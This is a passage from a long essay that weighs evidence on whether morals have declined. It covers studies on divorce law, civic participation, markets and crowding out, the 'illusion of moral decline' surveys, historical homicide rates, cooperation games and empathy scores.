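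Being able to leave also protects people. From about 1970, most American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared states that made this change at different times, and reported in 2006 that it reduced domestic violence by about 30 percent and also lowered suicide among women. They thought some women benefited without leaving, because a husband whose wife can leave has more reason to treat her well.

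American marriages also stopped becoming less stable. The divorce rate among married women has fallen by about a third since 1980, although this is partly because the couples most likely to divorce now tend not to marry.

### Bowling leagues and club meetings

In *The Culture of Narcissism* (1979), the American historian Christopher Lasch used "narcissist" in the psychiatric sense, for someone who feels empty and insecure beneath his self-regard and depends on other people's admiration. He blamed narcissism on large organisations, advertising and the experts who had taken over much of the work of raising children. He argued that parents who defer to experts lose confidence in their own authority, and that their children grow up unable to commit themselves to other people or to care much about the future.

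Lasch relied heavily on therapists' accounts of their patients, who are a poor sample of any population. Psychologists have since given a standard narcissism questionnaire to several generations of American students. Scores at first seemed to rise, but in 2017 Eunike Wetzel and colleagues adjusted for changes in how students understood the questions and found a slight fall between the 1990s and the 2010s. However, the questionnaire mostly measures confidence and love of attention, so it would probably miss the hollow, anxious person Lasch had in mind, and his claim remains largely untested.

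In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam reported that the average American went to about twelve club meetings a year in the mid-1970s and about five by 1999. Over roughly the same period, the number of times a year people had friends to the house fell from about fifteen to about eight. The title refers to the 40 percent fall in the number of Americans who bowled in leagues between 1980 and 1993, while the total number who bowled rose by 10 percent.

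Putnam attributed perhaps half of the decline to the passing of an unusually public-spirited generation, born before about 1940, and perhaps a quarter to television. He thought that suburban sprawl and commuting explained about a tenth, and pressure of time and money, including the spread of two-career families, another tenth at most. These estimates are rough, and generational change doesn't itself explain why people born later joined less, though Putnam suspected that the Second World War had made the older generation more cooperative. Not much of this is the individualism that Bellah described, since people can stay at home to watch television without believing that their friendships must serve their personal growth.

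Some of Putnam's figures exaggerate the loss. The political scientist Everett Ladd pointed out that many parents had left the national Parent-Teacher Association for independent groups at the same schools. But later figures mostly support Putnam. The polling firm Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque in 1999 and 47 percent in 2020. In government time-use surveys, the average time Americans spent with friends in person fell from about an hour a day in 2003 to a little over half an hour in 2019, before the pandemic.

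Putnam's longer history fits less well into a decline narrative. In *The Upswing* (2020), he and Shaylyn Romney Garrett traced American civic life back to the 1890s and found that it rose until about 1960 and then fell. By their measures, Americans in the 1890s were about as divided and self-centred as they are today. The period that many Americans take as their baseline was therefore a peak. Its clubs were also less open than their members may remember. The Elks, one of the largest fraternal orders, admitted only white men until 1973. Americans built this civic life in a country that already had big cities, free markets and individual rights, so none of these makes its decline inevitable.

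### What is right about self-fulfilment

In *The Ethics of Authenticity* (1991), the philosopher Charles Taylor agreed with critics of self-fulfilment that much of it is shallow, but he thought they had missed what was good in it. He regarded the shallow forms as debased versions of a real moral ideal, which he traced to the late eighteenth century and especially to the German philosopher Johann Gottfried Herder. According to this ideal, each person has their own way of being human and misses the point of their life if they only imitate others. Some people who leave a job or a marriage to fulfil themselves feel that they would be wasting their lives if they stayed, so they are trying to meet a standard, even if they apply it badly.

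Taylor argued against the shallow versions from premises their followers accept. People who want to be true to themselves want their choices to be significant, but nobody can make a thing significant just by choosing it. A man may be the only person with exactly 3,732 hairs on his head, but that is not an important part of who he is. He also could not make wiggling his toes in warm mud the purpose of his life by deciding that it was. Some things must therefore matter whatever he chooses, such as the needs of other people, the demands of nature or the call of God.

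Taylor added that people work out who they are by talking and arguing with those they love, sometimes long after those people have died. In his view, someone who treats a wife or friend as a replaceable means to self-fulfilment therefore damages the self he hopes to fulfil.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that only choice matters, but it offers less to the traditionalist who wants a vow to bind after love has gone. The painter Paul Gauguin, who left his wife and five children and eventually went to Tahiti, cared about his art and not just his own satisfaction. Taylor can say that Gauguin recognised a good outside himself, but that doesn't settle whether he owed more to his family than to his painting.

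### Capitalism and the habits it needs

The American sociologist Daniel Bell thought that capitalism itself had produced the self-indulgence that Lasch complained about. In *The Cultural Contradictions of Capitalism* (1976), he argued that capitalism destroys the self-restraint it depends on, because firms need employees who work hard and postpone pleasure but also customers who want pleasure now. In his view, nothing had done more to destroy the Protestant ethic of work and thrift than the instalment plan, which let people buy things before they had saved for them.

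The historian Lendol Calder drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Financing the American Dream* (1999). A family making monthly payments on a car had to keep to a budget and hold down a steady job, perhaps more strictly than a family saving up to buy one. Bell had expected the whole ethic of thrift and hard work to disappear. Americans did become less thrifty, and their saving fell from more than a tenth of disposable income in the 1970s to about 3 percent in the mid-2000s. But they went on working long hours, as people with debts must.

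The economist Fred Hirsch was more concerned with honesty than with thrift. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) he pointed out that no contract can cover everything, so buyers and sellers have to rely on each other to be truthful when nobody is checking. He thought people had inherited this habit from an older, largely religious morality, and that a market economy eroded it without replacing it. Böckenförde had made a similar argument about the free state. Hirsch's claim also needs a timescale, because commercial societies such as the Netherlands have supposedly been eroding this inheritance for four centuries and are still among the more honest countries in the world.

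Hirsch also explained why growing richer might not satisfy people. Once they have enough food and clothing, they compete for things that only some can have, such as the best jobs or a house with an unspoilt view. They are like a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. This competition may lead them to measure themselves and others by what they can afford.

Survey data offer some evidence of such a change in beliefs. In 1967 about 42 percent of new American college students told a national survey that being very well off financially was essential or very important to them. By 1987 about three-quarters said so. The share who gave the same importance to developing a meaningful philosophy of life fell from 86 percent to about 39 percent. Prudence may explain some of this, since over those years many more students from poorer families went to college and the prospects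 of workers without a degree got worse.

Materialistic people, roughly those who believe that money and possessions bring happiness and status, tend to be slightly less happy. In 2014, Helga Dittmar and colleagues combined 753 estimates of the link between materialism and well-being from 259 samples. With the most widely used questionnaires, the average correlation was about −0.19, so differences in materialism account for less than 4 percent of the differences in people's well-being. Some of the influence may also run the other way, since unhappy people may shop to cheer themselves up. The evidence supports the old warning that riches don't satisfy, but the effect is too small to show that consumer values have ruined many lives.

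### Fines, payments and favours

The political philosopher Michael Sandel argued in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012) that some goods change when people put a price on them. A price can weaken people's existing moral motives, an effect economists call crowding out. Sandel worried about people who already have a good motive, unlike MacIntyre's child, who plays chess for sweets and has no love of the game to lose.

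One of Sandel's examples is the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, a possible site for storing nuclear waste. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept the site, and 51 percent said yes. When the economists repeated the question with an offer of a yearly payment to every resident, support fell to 25 percent. They found little evidence that residents took the offer as a sign of greater danger. It seems that many villagers were willing to accept the waste as a duty to their country but not in exchange for money.

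The best-known experiment on crowding out concerns parents who were late to collect their children. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a twenty-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four. If parents were late, a teacher had to wait, and the contract specified no consequence. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random began to charge 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late, while the other four charged nothing.

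Parents responded to the fine by coming late more often. Before the fine, the six centres each averaged 8 late pick-ups a week. The average rose to about 16 while the fine was in force, and was nearly 19 in the last four weeks, after the centres had dropped the fine. In the four centres that never had a fine, the number fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. In the first, crowding out, parents had seen the waiting teacher as doing them a favour they ought not to abuse, but once they could pay for her time they felt free to buy as much as they liked. When the fine ended, they still treated her time as something to buy, now at a price of zero. In the second, which doesn't involve morals, parents hadn't known what the centre might do if they were often late, such as expel the child. The small fine showed them that the manager was lenient, and they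 remembered this after she withdrew it.

Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that their data could not refute either explanation. Later writers tend to repeat the crowding-out explanation, and Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) presented it as the original one when they set out to replicate the study. If the other explanation is correct, the parents had been acting out of caution all along rather than much consideration.

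A repeat of the study didn't settle the matter. For *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini recorded each family's lateness and gave another economist, Ariel Rubinstein, the chance to question the managers. Lateness again rose after the fine began, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. The families that had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. Either explanation could account for that, since these families presumably had the most use for the extra time.

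How a price is introduced seems to matter a good deal. A French city that fined parents for late pick-ups had the opposite result, with fewer late pick-ups a year later. The city had consulted parents beforehand and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents there had less reason to see the fine as the price of a service or to think it was the worst that could happen.

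Payments don't always crowd out good motives either. The British social scientist Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying for blood would reduce its supply and quality, and Sandel revived the argument. *Markets make us better people*, a reply to Sandel from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, denies both claims. It is mostly right about supply. In 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of 19 rewards for giving blood and found that 18 had increased donations. Many of the rewards were modest gifts, such as T-shirts and gift cards, which donors can accept without feeling that they have sold their blood.

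Very small payments may be the riskiest. In another experiment that Gneezy and Rustichini describe, students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students who had heard nothing about payment for answers.

### Mice, leprosy patients and forty-five experiments

Sandel's examples show what can happen when people put a price on something that had none. Some critics of markets go further and say that people behave worse whenever they trade. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, tested this in Bonn by offering people money to let a laboratory mouse die. The mice were healthy but surplus to research, and a laboratory would otherwise have killed them. Participants watched a video of mice being gassed before they decided, and the experimenters bought and looked after the mice that participants saved.

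In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46 percent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted 10 euros and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. In these pairs, 72 percent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less. In a larger market, which had seven buyers and nine sellers according to Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013), the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. Whether people chose alone or traded made little difference for goods that raised no moral question. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values.

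Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, replied that the experiment had its labels the wrong way round, because deciding alone is closer to ordinary shopping than bargaining is. A shopper decides alone whether to pay more for fair-trade chocolate, much as the people who decided alone could save a mouse by giving up 10 euros, and shoppers hardly ever haggle. Breyer and Weimann also counted the deaths. About 46 percent of the mice died when people decided alone and 48 percent when pairs bargained. The shares were close because a bargain needs two people to agree, and some pairs never did. But the experiment was about people's values, and someone who is willing to let a mouse die has the same values whether or not a partner accepts the deal.

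A more damaging objection is that the people who decided alone did so once, while those who bargained did so ten times. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of trading and repetition. In their experiment in Zurich, people could take up to 20 Swiss francs for themselves or have the experimenters give a charity 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some decided alone and others bargained in pairs. In each group, some did so once and others ten times. The table shows how many were willing, at least once, to give up the operation for 10 francs or less.

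| | Decided once | Decided ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

People who decided once behaved the same whether they traded or not. Repetition made a large difference. Among people who decided ten times, the small gap between those who traded and those who did not could easily be due to chance, and it disappears if one counts each person's typical decision instead of their worst.

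About 60 percent of those who decided alone ten times changed their minds at least once about how much money they would need to give up the operation. In their most generous round they matched people who made only one decision, but nearly nine in ten gave up the operation for 10 francs or less at least once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good decision in one round may have felt like permission for a bad one in another. Traders face the same temptation repeatedly, but so do nurses, police officers and tax inspectors.

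Bartling and colleagues caution that they haven't shown markets to be harmless. An earlier study by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao gives some reason for that caution. Many of the Swiss participants paid extra for a product made without harming a third party, and the Adam Smith Institute cited the study in its reply to Sandel. But buyers in that market still showed less concern for the third party than people who made a similar choice outside it.

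A single experiment can easily mislead because so much depends on its design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, therefore invited research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave worse. They ran 45 of the designs online, with 18,123 participants. In one, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some of them won a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed at a computer task for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

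On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. If we picked at random one person who had competed and one who hadn't, the competitor would be the better behaved about 48 times in 100. The results varied widely between experimental designs, and in one of them competition clearly made people behave better. Huber and colleagues found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated highest. The experiments used short tasks among strangers for small sums, so they don't show how thirty years in a ruthless firm affects someone, but they make it unlikely that a little competition is enough to corrupt people.

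### The case for commerce

Many eighteenth-century writers thought that trade made people better, although Christian theologians had long condemned avarice as a deadly sin. Public Books' *B-Sides*, an essay on the economist Albert Hirschman, describes how, after the religious wars, writers began to see the pursuit of gain as a calm interest that could restrain fanaticism and the lust for power. They spoke of *doux commerce*, or gentle commerce. The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle" (quoted in Scialabba, *How Sweet Is It?*, 2014). The reasoning is that a merchant who wants customers to come back has to be honest, punctual and polite, even to people whose religion he despises.

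European merchants were then shipping tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year, so commerce didn't make them gentle towards everyone. Montesquieu himself also admitted that in countries where people care only about trade, they do even the smallest acts of humanity for money. This is very close to Sandel's complaint, even though Montesquieu helped found the theory that Sandel's critics defend.

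In *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, Hirschman (1982) compared the belief that commerce makes people gentler with three rival views. Writers in one tradition, including Bell and Hirsch, expected capitalism to destroy its own moral basis. A second group blamed a country's troubles on markets too weak to sweep away its feudal past. A third thought the United States had suffered from having no feudal past, because it lacked traditions that might have checked its liberalism. Hirschman noticed that people who held one of these views seldom discussed the others.

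He suggested that gentle commerce and self-destruction might operate at the same time. People who trade may learn to trust and understand one another while also learning to calculate in parts of life where they previously did not. The moral basis of a market society would then constantly wear away and be rebuilt, and whether it grew or shrank would depend on the time and place. Researchers can look for both the gains and the losses, which may appear in different relationships.

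*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) provides the best evidence for moral gains from markets. The researchers ran three bargaining experiments in 15 populations, from foragers and herders to wage-earners in Missouri. In the simplest experiment, a person received a sum of money and decided how much to give to an anonymous member of the same community. The researchers measured each population's dependence on markets by the share of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. People in populations that bought more of their food tended to divide the money more equally.

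This is a correlation, and fair-minded people may find it easier to trade. It still counts against the view that markets make people selfish, because people who hardly used markets made some of the lowest offers. Those people could still be generous at home. Foragers such as the Hadza of Tanzania routinely share meat with their camp, but they had less practice than people in market towns at dealing fairly with strangers.

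The parents in Haifa, by contrast, saw the same teachers every afternoon, and the villagers of Wolfenschiessen were thinking of their own country. The defensible part of the decline claim concerns relationships like these. A badly chosen price can weaken goodwill between people who have dealt with each other as neighbours or fellow citizens, and removing the price may not restore it. Americans have also spent less time together since the 1960s, for reasons that include television as well as any change in values. Neither finding supports the broader claim that markets or individualism have made people worse in general, and Henrich's results count against it.

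Even where the loss is real, it comes with some independence from relatives. If a hunter in a forager camp breaks his leg, his relatives are bound to feed him, but he is in trouble if they dislike him. A worker in Missouri with the same injury relies on savings, insurance or a government cheque, and is in trouble if he has no money and fits no government programme. He is more likely than the hunter to eat alone, but he can choose whom he eats with, which the hunter mostly can't.

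## Whether people behave worse than they did

The experiments on fines and markets tested particular causes of moral decline, but they don't show whether there has been a general decline. When pollsters ask whether other people have become less honest, helpful or respectful, majorities nearly always say yes.

In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Mastroianni and Gilbert argued that these majorities are mistaken. They used 12,492,983 survey responses from at least 60 nations. About 575,000 were to questions about whether morals had changed. Nearly all the rest were to questions about how people were behaving at the time, and they compared these answers across the years. They used "morality" to mean everyday kindness, honesty and decency. They left out matters whose moral importance people dispute or have changed their minds about, such as going to church or men holding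 doors for women.

### What people believe about the past

Mastroianni and Gilbert found 177 poll questions about moral change that pollsters had asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 149 of them (84 percent), most people said that morals had got worse. In 59 other countries, most people reported decline on 50 of 58 questions (86 percent). Those polls date only from 1996 to 2007, so the claim that people have believed in decline for 70 years is based only on American polls.

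Americans' answers were more considered than general grumbling. They reported more decline over a decade than over a year, as we would expect if they believed it was continuous. They also saw some improvements, with 59 percent saying the treatment of African Americans had improved and 50 percent saying the same of gay people.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also concluded that Americans have reported decline at the same rate throughout. They estimated that the share reporting it rose by 0.07 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from zero. But the margin of error included rises of up to 0.24 points a year, which would add up to about 17 points over 70 years. A critic on the blog Just the Social Facts (*Bad to worse?*, 2026) argues that a change in the mix of questions could also hide a trend. The 177 polls used more than 70 different questions, and people asked whether neighbours help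 each other less than they did 25 years ago will answer differently from people asked whether crime has risen in the last eight years.

The critic therefore looked at two questions that pollsters had often repeated. Satisfaction with the country's direction in morals and ethics clearly fell. Answers about whether moral values were getting better or worse showed no clear trend, though they may have become more negative after 2004. So Americans may well have become gloomier about morals. Satisfaction also rose for a while after the September 11 attacks in 2001, which suggests that people's answers partly reflect events and not only a fixed habit of mind.

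Polls like these show how many people see a decline but not how large they think it is. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore asked Americans online to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a seven-point scale. In the largest of these surveys, 698 people gave an average rating of 4.91 to people in 2000, 4.76 to people in 2010 and 4.39 to people in 2020. Both liberals and conservatives saw a decline, though conservatives saw a larger one. In another survey, respondents thought both that individuals had become worse over fifteen years and that the young were worse than the old people they had replaced.

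Older respondents reported more decline in total, but only because they were looking back over more years. Young and old reported about the same amount of decline per year of their lives.

### A decline that starts at birth

One of these surveys, Study 5b, asked 387 Americans about years before they were born as well as years they had lived through. On average, they thought that people had been getting worse since about the time of their own birth, but not before it.

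Clearer Thinking's *Report #10* (2024) describes an independent attempt to repeat the survey. The team registered its plan in advance and kept 533 of the 721 participants, excluding those who failed attention or consistency checks. Before the team collected any data, Mastroianni told them he would be very surprised if people did not rate the present below the year they turned 20. The table shows the difference between the average ratings for each pair of years. A negative number means respondents rated people in the later year as worse.

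| Years compared | Original (387 people) | Replication (533 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Today and the year they turned 20 | −0.68 | −0.73 |
| The year they turned 20 and the year of their birth | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| The year of their birth and 20 years earlier | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| 20 and 40 years before their birth | +0.09 | +0.09 |

In both surveys, only the two differences within people's lifetimes were statistically significant. The replication makes it very likely that many Americans hold this belief about the past, but it didn't test whether the belief is true.

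The pattern of survey answers gives some reason to doubt that people behave worse than they did. A typical respondent born in 1955 thinks people became less kind between 1955 and 1995, while one born in 1995 sees little change over those years and thinks the decline began afterwards. If they mean the same thing by kindness, they can't both be right. This is good evidence of an illusion because it doesn't depend on any record of how people behaved.

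Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the illusion by two biases. People pay more attention to bad news about strangers than to good news, and journalists supply more of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. Someone who compares the two sees a decline even if nothing has changed. On this theory, people should see less decline among their friends, about whom they know mostly good things, and in the years before they were born, of which they have no memories.

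Study 5b fits the prediction about the years before birth. To test the prediction about friends, Mastroianni and Gilbert surveyed another 283 people, who thought that people in general had become worse since 2005 but that the people they knew personally in both years had become better. This result is less secure because the analysis excluded more than four in ten of the original 500 respondents, mostly for failing an attention check. With them included, the perceived decline among people in general is no longer statistically significant. Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that their surveys show only that these biases could produce the illusion.

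The psychiatrist Scott Alexander proposed a different explanation in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He suggests that people absorb the morality of the time when they were born and judge every later year by it. Someone born in 1940 may have learned that good people go to church, stay chaste until marriage and work hard. By 2020 most Americans were no longer trying to live like that, so they did worse by that standard. If he is right, the respondents born in 1955 and 1995 are using different standards, so they don't contradict each other and neither is suffering from an illusion.

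Alexander's theory fits people's complaints about sex or patriotism, but it fits Study 5b less well. The people of 1915 were not trying to live by the standards of 1955 either, so someone born in 1955 should rate them below the people of 1955. Alexander noticed such a tendency in the original survey, where people rated 40 years before their birth slightly lower than 20 years before it. The replication found a difference of the same size but concluded that it was too small to matter. Alexander could answer that most people know too little about 1915 to judge it. Both explanations may be partly right, with bad news making strangers seem unkind and changed standards making them seem loose or irreverent.

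### Flat ratings and falling trust

Even if people exaggerate moral decline, some decline may have occurred. Mastroianni and Gilbert looked for it in polls that asked about current behaviour without asking for a comparison with the past. Pollsters might ask whether people mostly try to be helpful, or whether respondents had been treated with respect the day before or had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue. If kindness had been falling for decades, the answers should have worsened.

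Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 survey questions about moral behavior that pollsters had put to 4,483,136 Americans between 1965 and 2020, repeating each one after at least ten years. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 percent of the variance in people's answers. In surveys of another 7.4 million people, mostly outside the United States, it explained less than 0.2 percent. They concluded that any change was negligible.

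Those percentages make changes look smaller than they are. One question is whether most people can be trusted, and the share of Americans who say yes has fallen from about 45 to about 30 percent in some fifty years. This fall accounts for 0.8 percent of the variance, a figure that puzzled Alexander but is correct. Suppose that trust fell steadily and pollsters questioned equal numbers of people each year. Over the whole period, a little under four in ten said yes, and the variance of a yes-or-no answer with that average is about 0.23. The variance of the yearly averages is only 0.15 squared divided by 12, or about 0.0019, which is 0.8 percent of 0.23. Americans disagree so much about trust in any one year that even a one-third fall in the share who trust others adds little to the total variance.

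Mastroianni and Gilbert supported their conclusion with a second test, which counted a trend as negligible if it was within a tenth of a standard deviation. Trust fell fifteen points over the half-century, or about three-tenths of a standard deviation, yet the test counted this fall as negligible. The limit therefore can't have applied to the total change.

Americans' trust in one another has fallen by a fairly large amount, though the fall may have stopped. The Pew Research Center found that 34 percent of Americans trusted most people in 2018 and again in 2023–24. Trust has risen in some other countries. In Denmark, according to Kim Sønderskov and Peter Dinesen, the share who trust most people rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 79 percent in 2009. A writer who blames the American decline on something Denmark also has, such as secularism or a large welfare state, has to explain why trust rose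 in Denmark.

Trust is also an opinion about other people's conduct, not a measure of it. Americans may trust each other less because their neighbours have become less reliable, or because they watch more crime on television. If people saw more bad news, the biases that Mastroianni and Gilbert describe could lower trust without any change in conduct.

### If standards fall along with conduct

Ratings could also stay flat while conduct got much worse, because people may judge behaviour by what they are used to. Mastroianni and Gilbert illustrate the problem with traffic. If drivers in Los Angeles called the traffic "heavy" in 1942 and again in 2022, it would be a mistake to conclude that the number of cars had stayed the same. People who are used to rudeness may likewise call a neighbour respectful for behaviour that would have shocked their grandparents.

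Mastroianni and Gilbert reply that most of their questions concern definite acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in line, and the words "stranger" and "line" are unlikely to have changed meaning between 2010 and 2020. This is a good answer for the years it covers, but Alexander found that most of the American questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. Only one goes back to the 1960s, and three more to the 1970s. People who say that morals have declined since their childhood are usually comparing the present with a time before 2000, which few of these questions cover.

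Pollsters in the 1960s asked Americans whether there was anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. About a third said yes, the same share as now, although police now record roughly two and a half times as much violent crime per head as they did then. Alexander suggests that many people moved to safer suburbs when crime rose, so they felt no more afraid than before.

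As with Himmelfarb's English figures, murder is a better guide than crime recorded by the police. The American murder rate was 5.1 per 100,000 people in 1960, about twice that in 1980, and 5.0 in 2024. But doctors now save many people who would have died of the same wounds in 1960. Anthony Harris and colleagues estimated in 2002 that without these medical advances the country would have had at least 45,000 murders a year in the late 1990s instead of fewer than 20,000. Their estimate is probably too high, because it relies on police records of assaults, which had become more complete. Even so, Americans are probably still somewhat more violent than they were in 1960, though much less so than in 1990.

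### Seven centuries of homicide

Over a longer period, homicide has fallen so far that disputes about the records are unlikely to overturn the finding. The criminologist Manuel Eisner collected estimates from coroners' rolls and court records for several parts of Europe. England had about 23 homicides a year per 100,000 people in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, about 7 in the sixteenth, and no more than 2 by 1800. The rate has stayed near 1 for most of the time since. Medieval Italian towns had rates of about 50.

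Historians can only guess at the population of a medieval county, so the early homicide rates could easily be wrong by half. But halving the English figure would still leave it about ten times the modern one. Better medicine can't explain most of the fall either, because the fall was largely over by 1800, when surgeons could do little for a stab wound to the stomach.

Medieval homicides were often committed by ordinary men with knives in quarrels over drink, debts or insults, so the decline in homicide is evidence about how people treat each other. It counts against any story in which Europeans behaved best when they shared a faith or lived in villages. It doesn't measure the violence of governments, which killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century. It also can't show that people became kinder, because courts and police may have made stabbing someone too risky.

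### Cooperation with strangers

Researchers have had students play the same kinds of cooperation game since the 1950s, so there is a record of how people behaved that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 40 points each, and if both defect, they get 20. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 60. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the public goods game, a larger group faces a similar choice about how much to contribute to a common fund.

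*Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 American studies of such games from 1956 to 2017, with 63,342 participants in 660 samples. It tested the common belief that cooperation had declined and found that it had risen slightly. Mastroianni told the science magazine Nautilus that the increase was 10 percentage points, while other accounts put it at 21 percent. The researchers' statistical model implies a rise of about 9 points over the 61 years if roughly half of all choices were cooperative. A rise of 9 or 10 points is about a fifth of the starting level, so the two figures are compatible.

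In their *Supplementary Materials*, Yuan and colleagues report that the rise remained after they accounted for the share of men, group size, and whether players could talk to or punish each other. However, it was small compared with the differences between studies, since the year explained only about 2 percent of the variation. In one exploratory analysis, the whole increase occurred between 1968 and 1999, with no change afterwards, but a slightly different analysis showed no significant change in any single period. Of the 660 samples, 626 consisted of college students, who were a much more select group in 1956 than in 2017.

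*The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for 254 Chinese studies with 29,249 participants. Cooperation rose in China too, and by a larger amount in only twenty years, from 1999 to 2019. According to many decline narratives, the rapid urbanisation and growing wealth of those years should have made people more selfish.

The public doesn't expect these results. Yi Liu and colleagues asked 628 Americans and 449 Chinese to estimate what share of people would have cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma in various years from 1960 on, and offered a bonus for accurate guesses. People in both countries thought cooperation had fallen steadily, according to a 2026 report on the news site Silicon Canals. The bonus makes it harder to dismiss these estimates as expressions of mood. About 65 percent of the Americans and 62 percent of the Chinese also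 said that people were becoming less considerate, helpful or cooperative in general.

In Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* (2026), one referee raised a puzzle. People tend to cooperate when they expect others to, so a widespread belief that cooperation is collapsing ought to make it collapse. Perhaps people think badly of society in general but expect the person they are dealing with to cooperate. This would fit Mastroianni and Gilbert's finding that people exempt their own friends and colleagues from the decline. Cooperation may also depend on things other than trust, such as reputation and rules.

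Games played with strangers for small stakes can't show whether people are more faithful to their spouses or more patient with their parents. The results are also compatible with Robert Putnam's finding that Americans went to fewer club meetings. From the 1970s to the 1990s, Americans seem to have spent less time with people they knew without becoming less fair to strangers.

### Empathy scores and virtue words

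One well-known series, of empathy scores among American college students, did fall sharply for a time. In *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time* (2011), Sara Konrath, Edward O'Brien and Courtney Hsing combined 72 samples, totalling 13,737 students who had completed a standard questionnaire between 1979 and 2009. The students rated how well various statements described them, such as that they often felt concern for people less fortunate than themselves. Scores fell for this kind of concern and, less steeply, for the habit of seeing things from other people's point of view.

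Medical Xpress (2010) quoted Konrath as saying that students were "about 40 percent lower in empathy" than those of 20 or 30 years before. The drop was real and not tiny, but it was much smaller than that figure suggests. The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Psycho kids today*, calculated from the study's own graph that the average score for concern had fallen from about 3.9 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, or about 10 percent. The 40 percent figure seems to describe a change in rank. An average student in 2009 would have stood at about the 30th percentile of students thirty years earlier, and 30 is 40 percent less than 50.

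The decline then reversed. *The Kids Are Alright* (Konrath, Davis and colleagues, 2022) added two large national surveys of young people, extended the series to 2018, and found that empathy fell until 2008 and began to rise after the financial crisis. *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2024) later presented the full analysis. *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (Vitaglione and Van Allen, 2024), a much smaller study of 178 students, found that fellow feeling had recovered but skill at taking another person's point of view was still falling. A writer in 2010 could reasonably have seen the empathy scores as evidence that individualism was eroding young people's concern for others. That explanation must now account for why the scores recovered in a country that had not become noticeably less individualistic.

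Konrath and Yuan both relied mostly on American college students. Over much of the same period, students came to describe themselves on the questionnaire as less caring, but they cooperated at least as much in the games. Either the questionnaire and the games measure different things, or students who say they feel little for the unfortunate are not much more likely to cheat them.

Counts of words in books are even less direct evidence of how people behave. Pelin Kesebir and Selin Kesebir reported in 2012 that general moral words such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" became rarer in American books over the twentieth century, as did about three-quarters of 50 words for particular virtues, such as "honesty" and "patience". This seems to support Gertrude Himmelfarb's view that people had stopped talking about virtues. But Melissa Wheeler, Melanie McGrath and Nick Haslam found a more mixed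 pattern in the use of 304 moral words in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. General moral words and words about purity fell until about 1980 and then rose sharply. Words about harm and care also rose sharply after 1980. Words about loyalty to the group rose throughout the century, and words about authority peaked in the late 1960s.

Both studies used Google's collection of scanned books, in which scientific and technical works make up a growing share over the century. Such works rarely use words like "patience", so this change alone would make virtue words rarer. Even in a perfect sample, the word "honesty" might become common because people value it or because they keep lying to each other. The Boston synod of 1679, for example, talked about sin a great deal when it complained about how people behaved.

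### Virtues that the surveys left out

Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence concerns how people treat each other, but many people who believe in moral decline are thinking of other things. Alexander checked their hundred or so questions about present conduct and found none on sex, marriage, child-rearing, drugs, loyalty, hard work, respect for elders or God. By those measures the United States has changed a great deal. He estimates that between 1940 and 2020 the share of people who had sex before marriage rose from about 20 to 75 percent, and the share who had used marijuana rose from 4 to 49 percent.

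A traditionalist who calls these changes a moral decline is not mistaken about the facts. Mastroianni and Gilbert left such matters out because they wanted a standard that most Americans share. But they described their result as showing that "the perception of moral decline" is unfounded, when they had tested only the perception that people have become less kind and honest.

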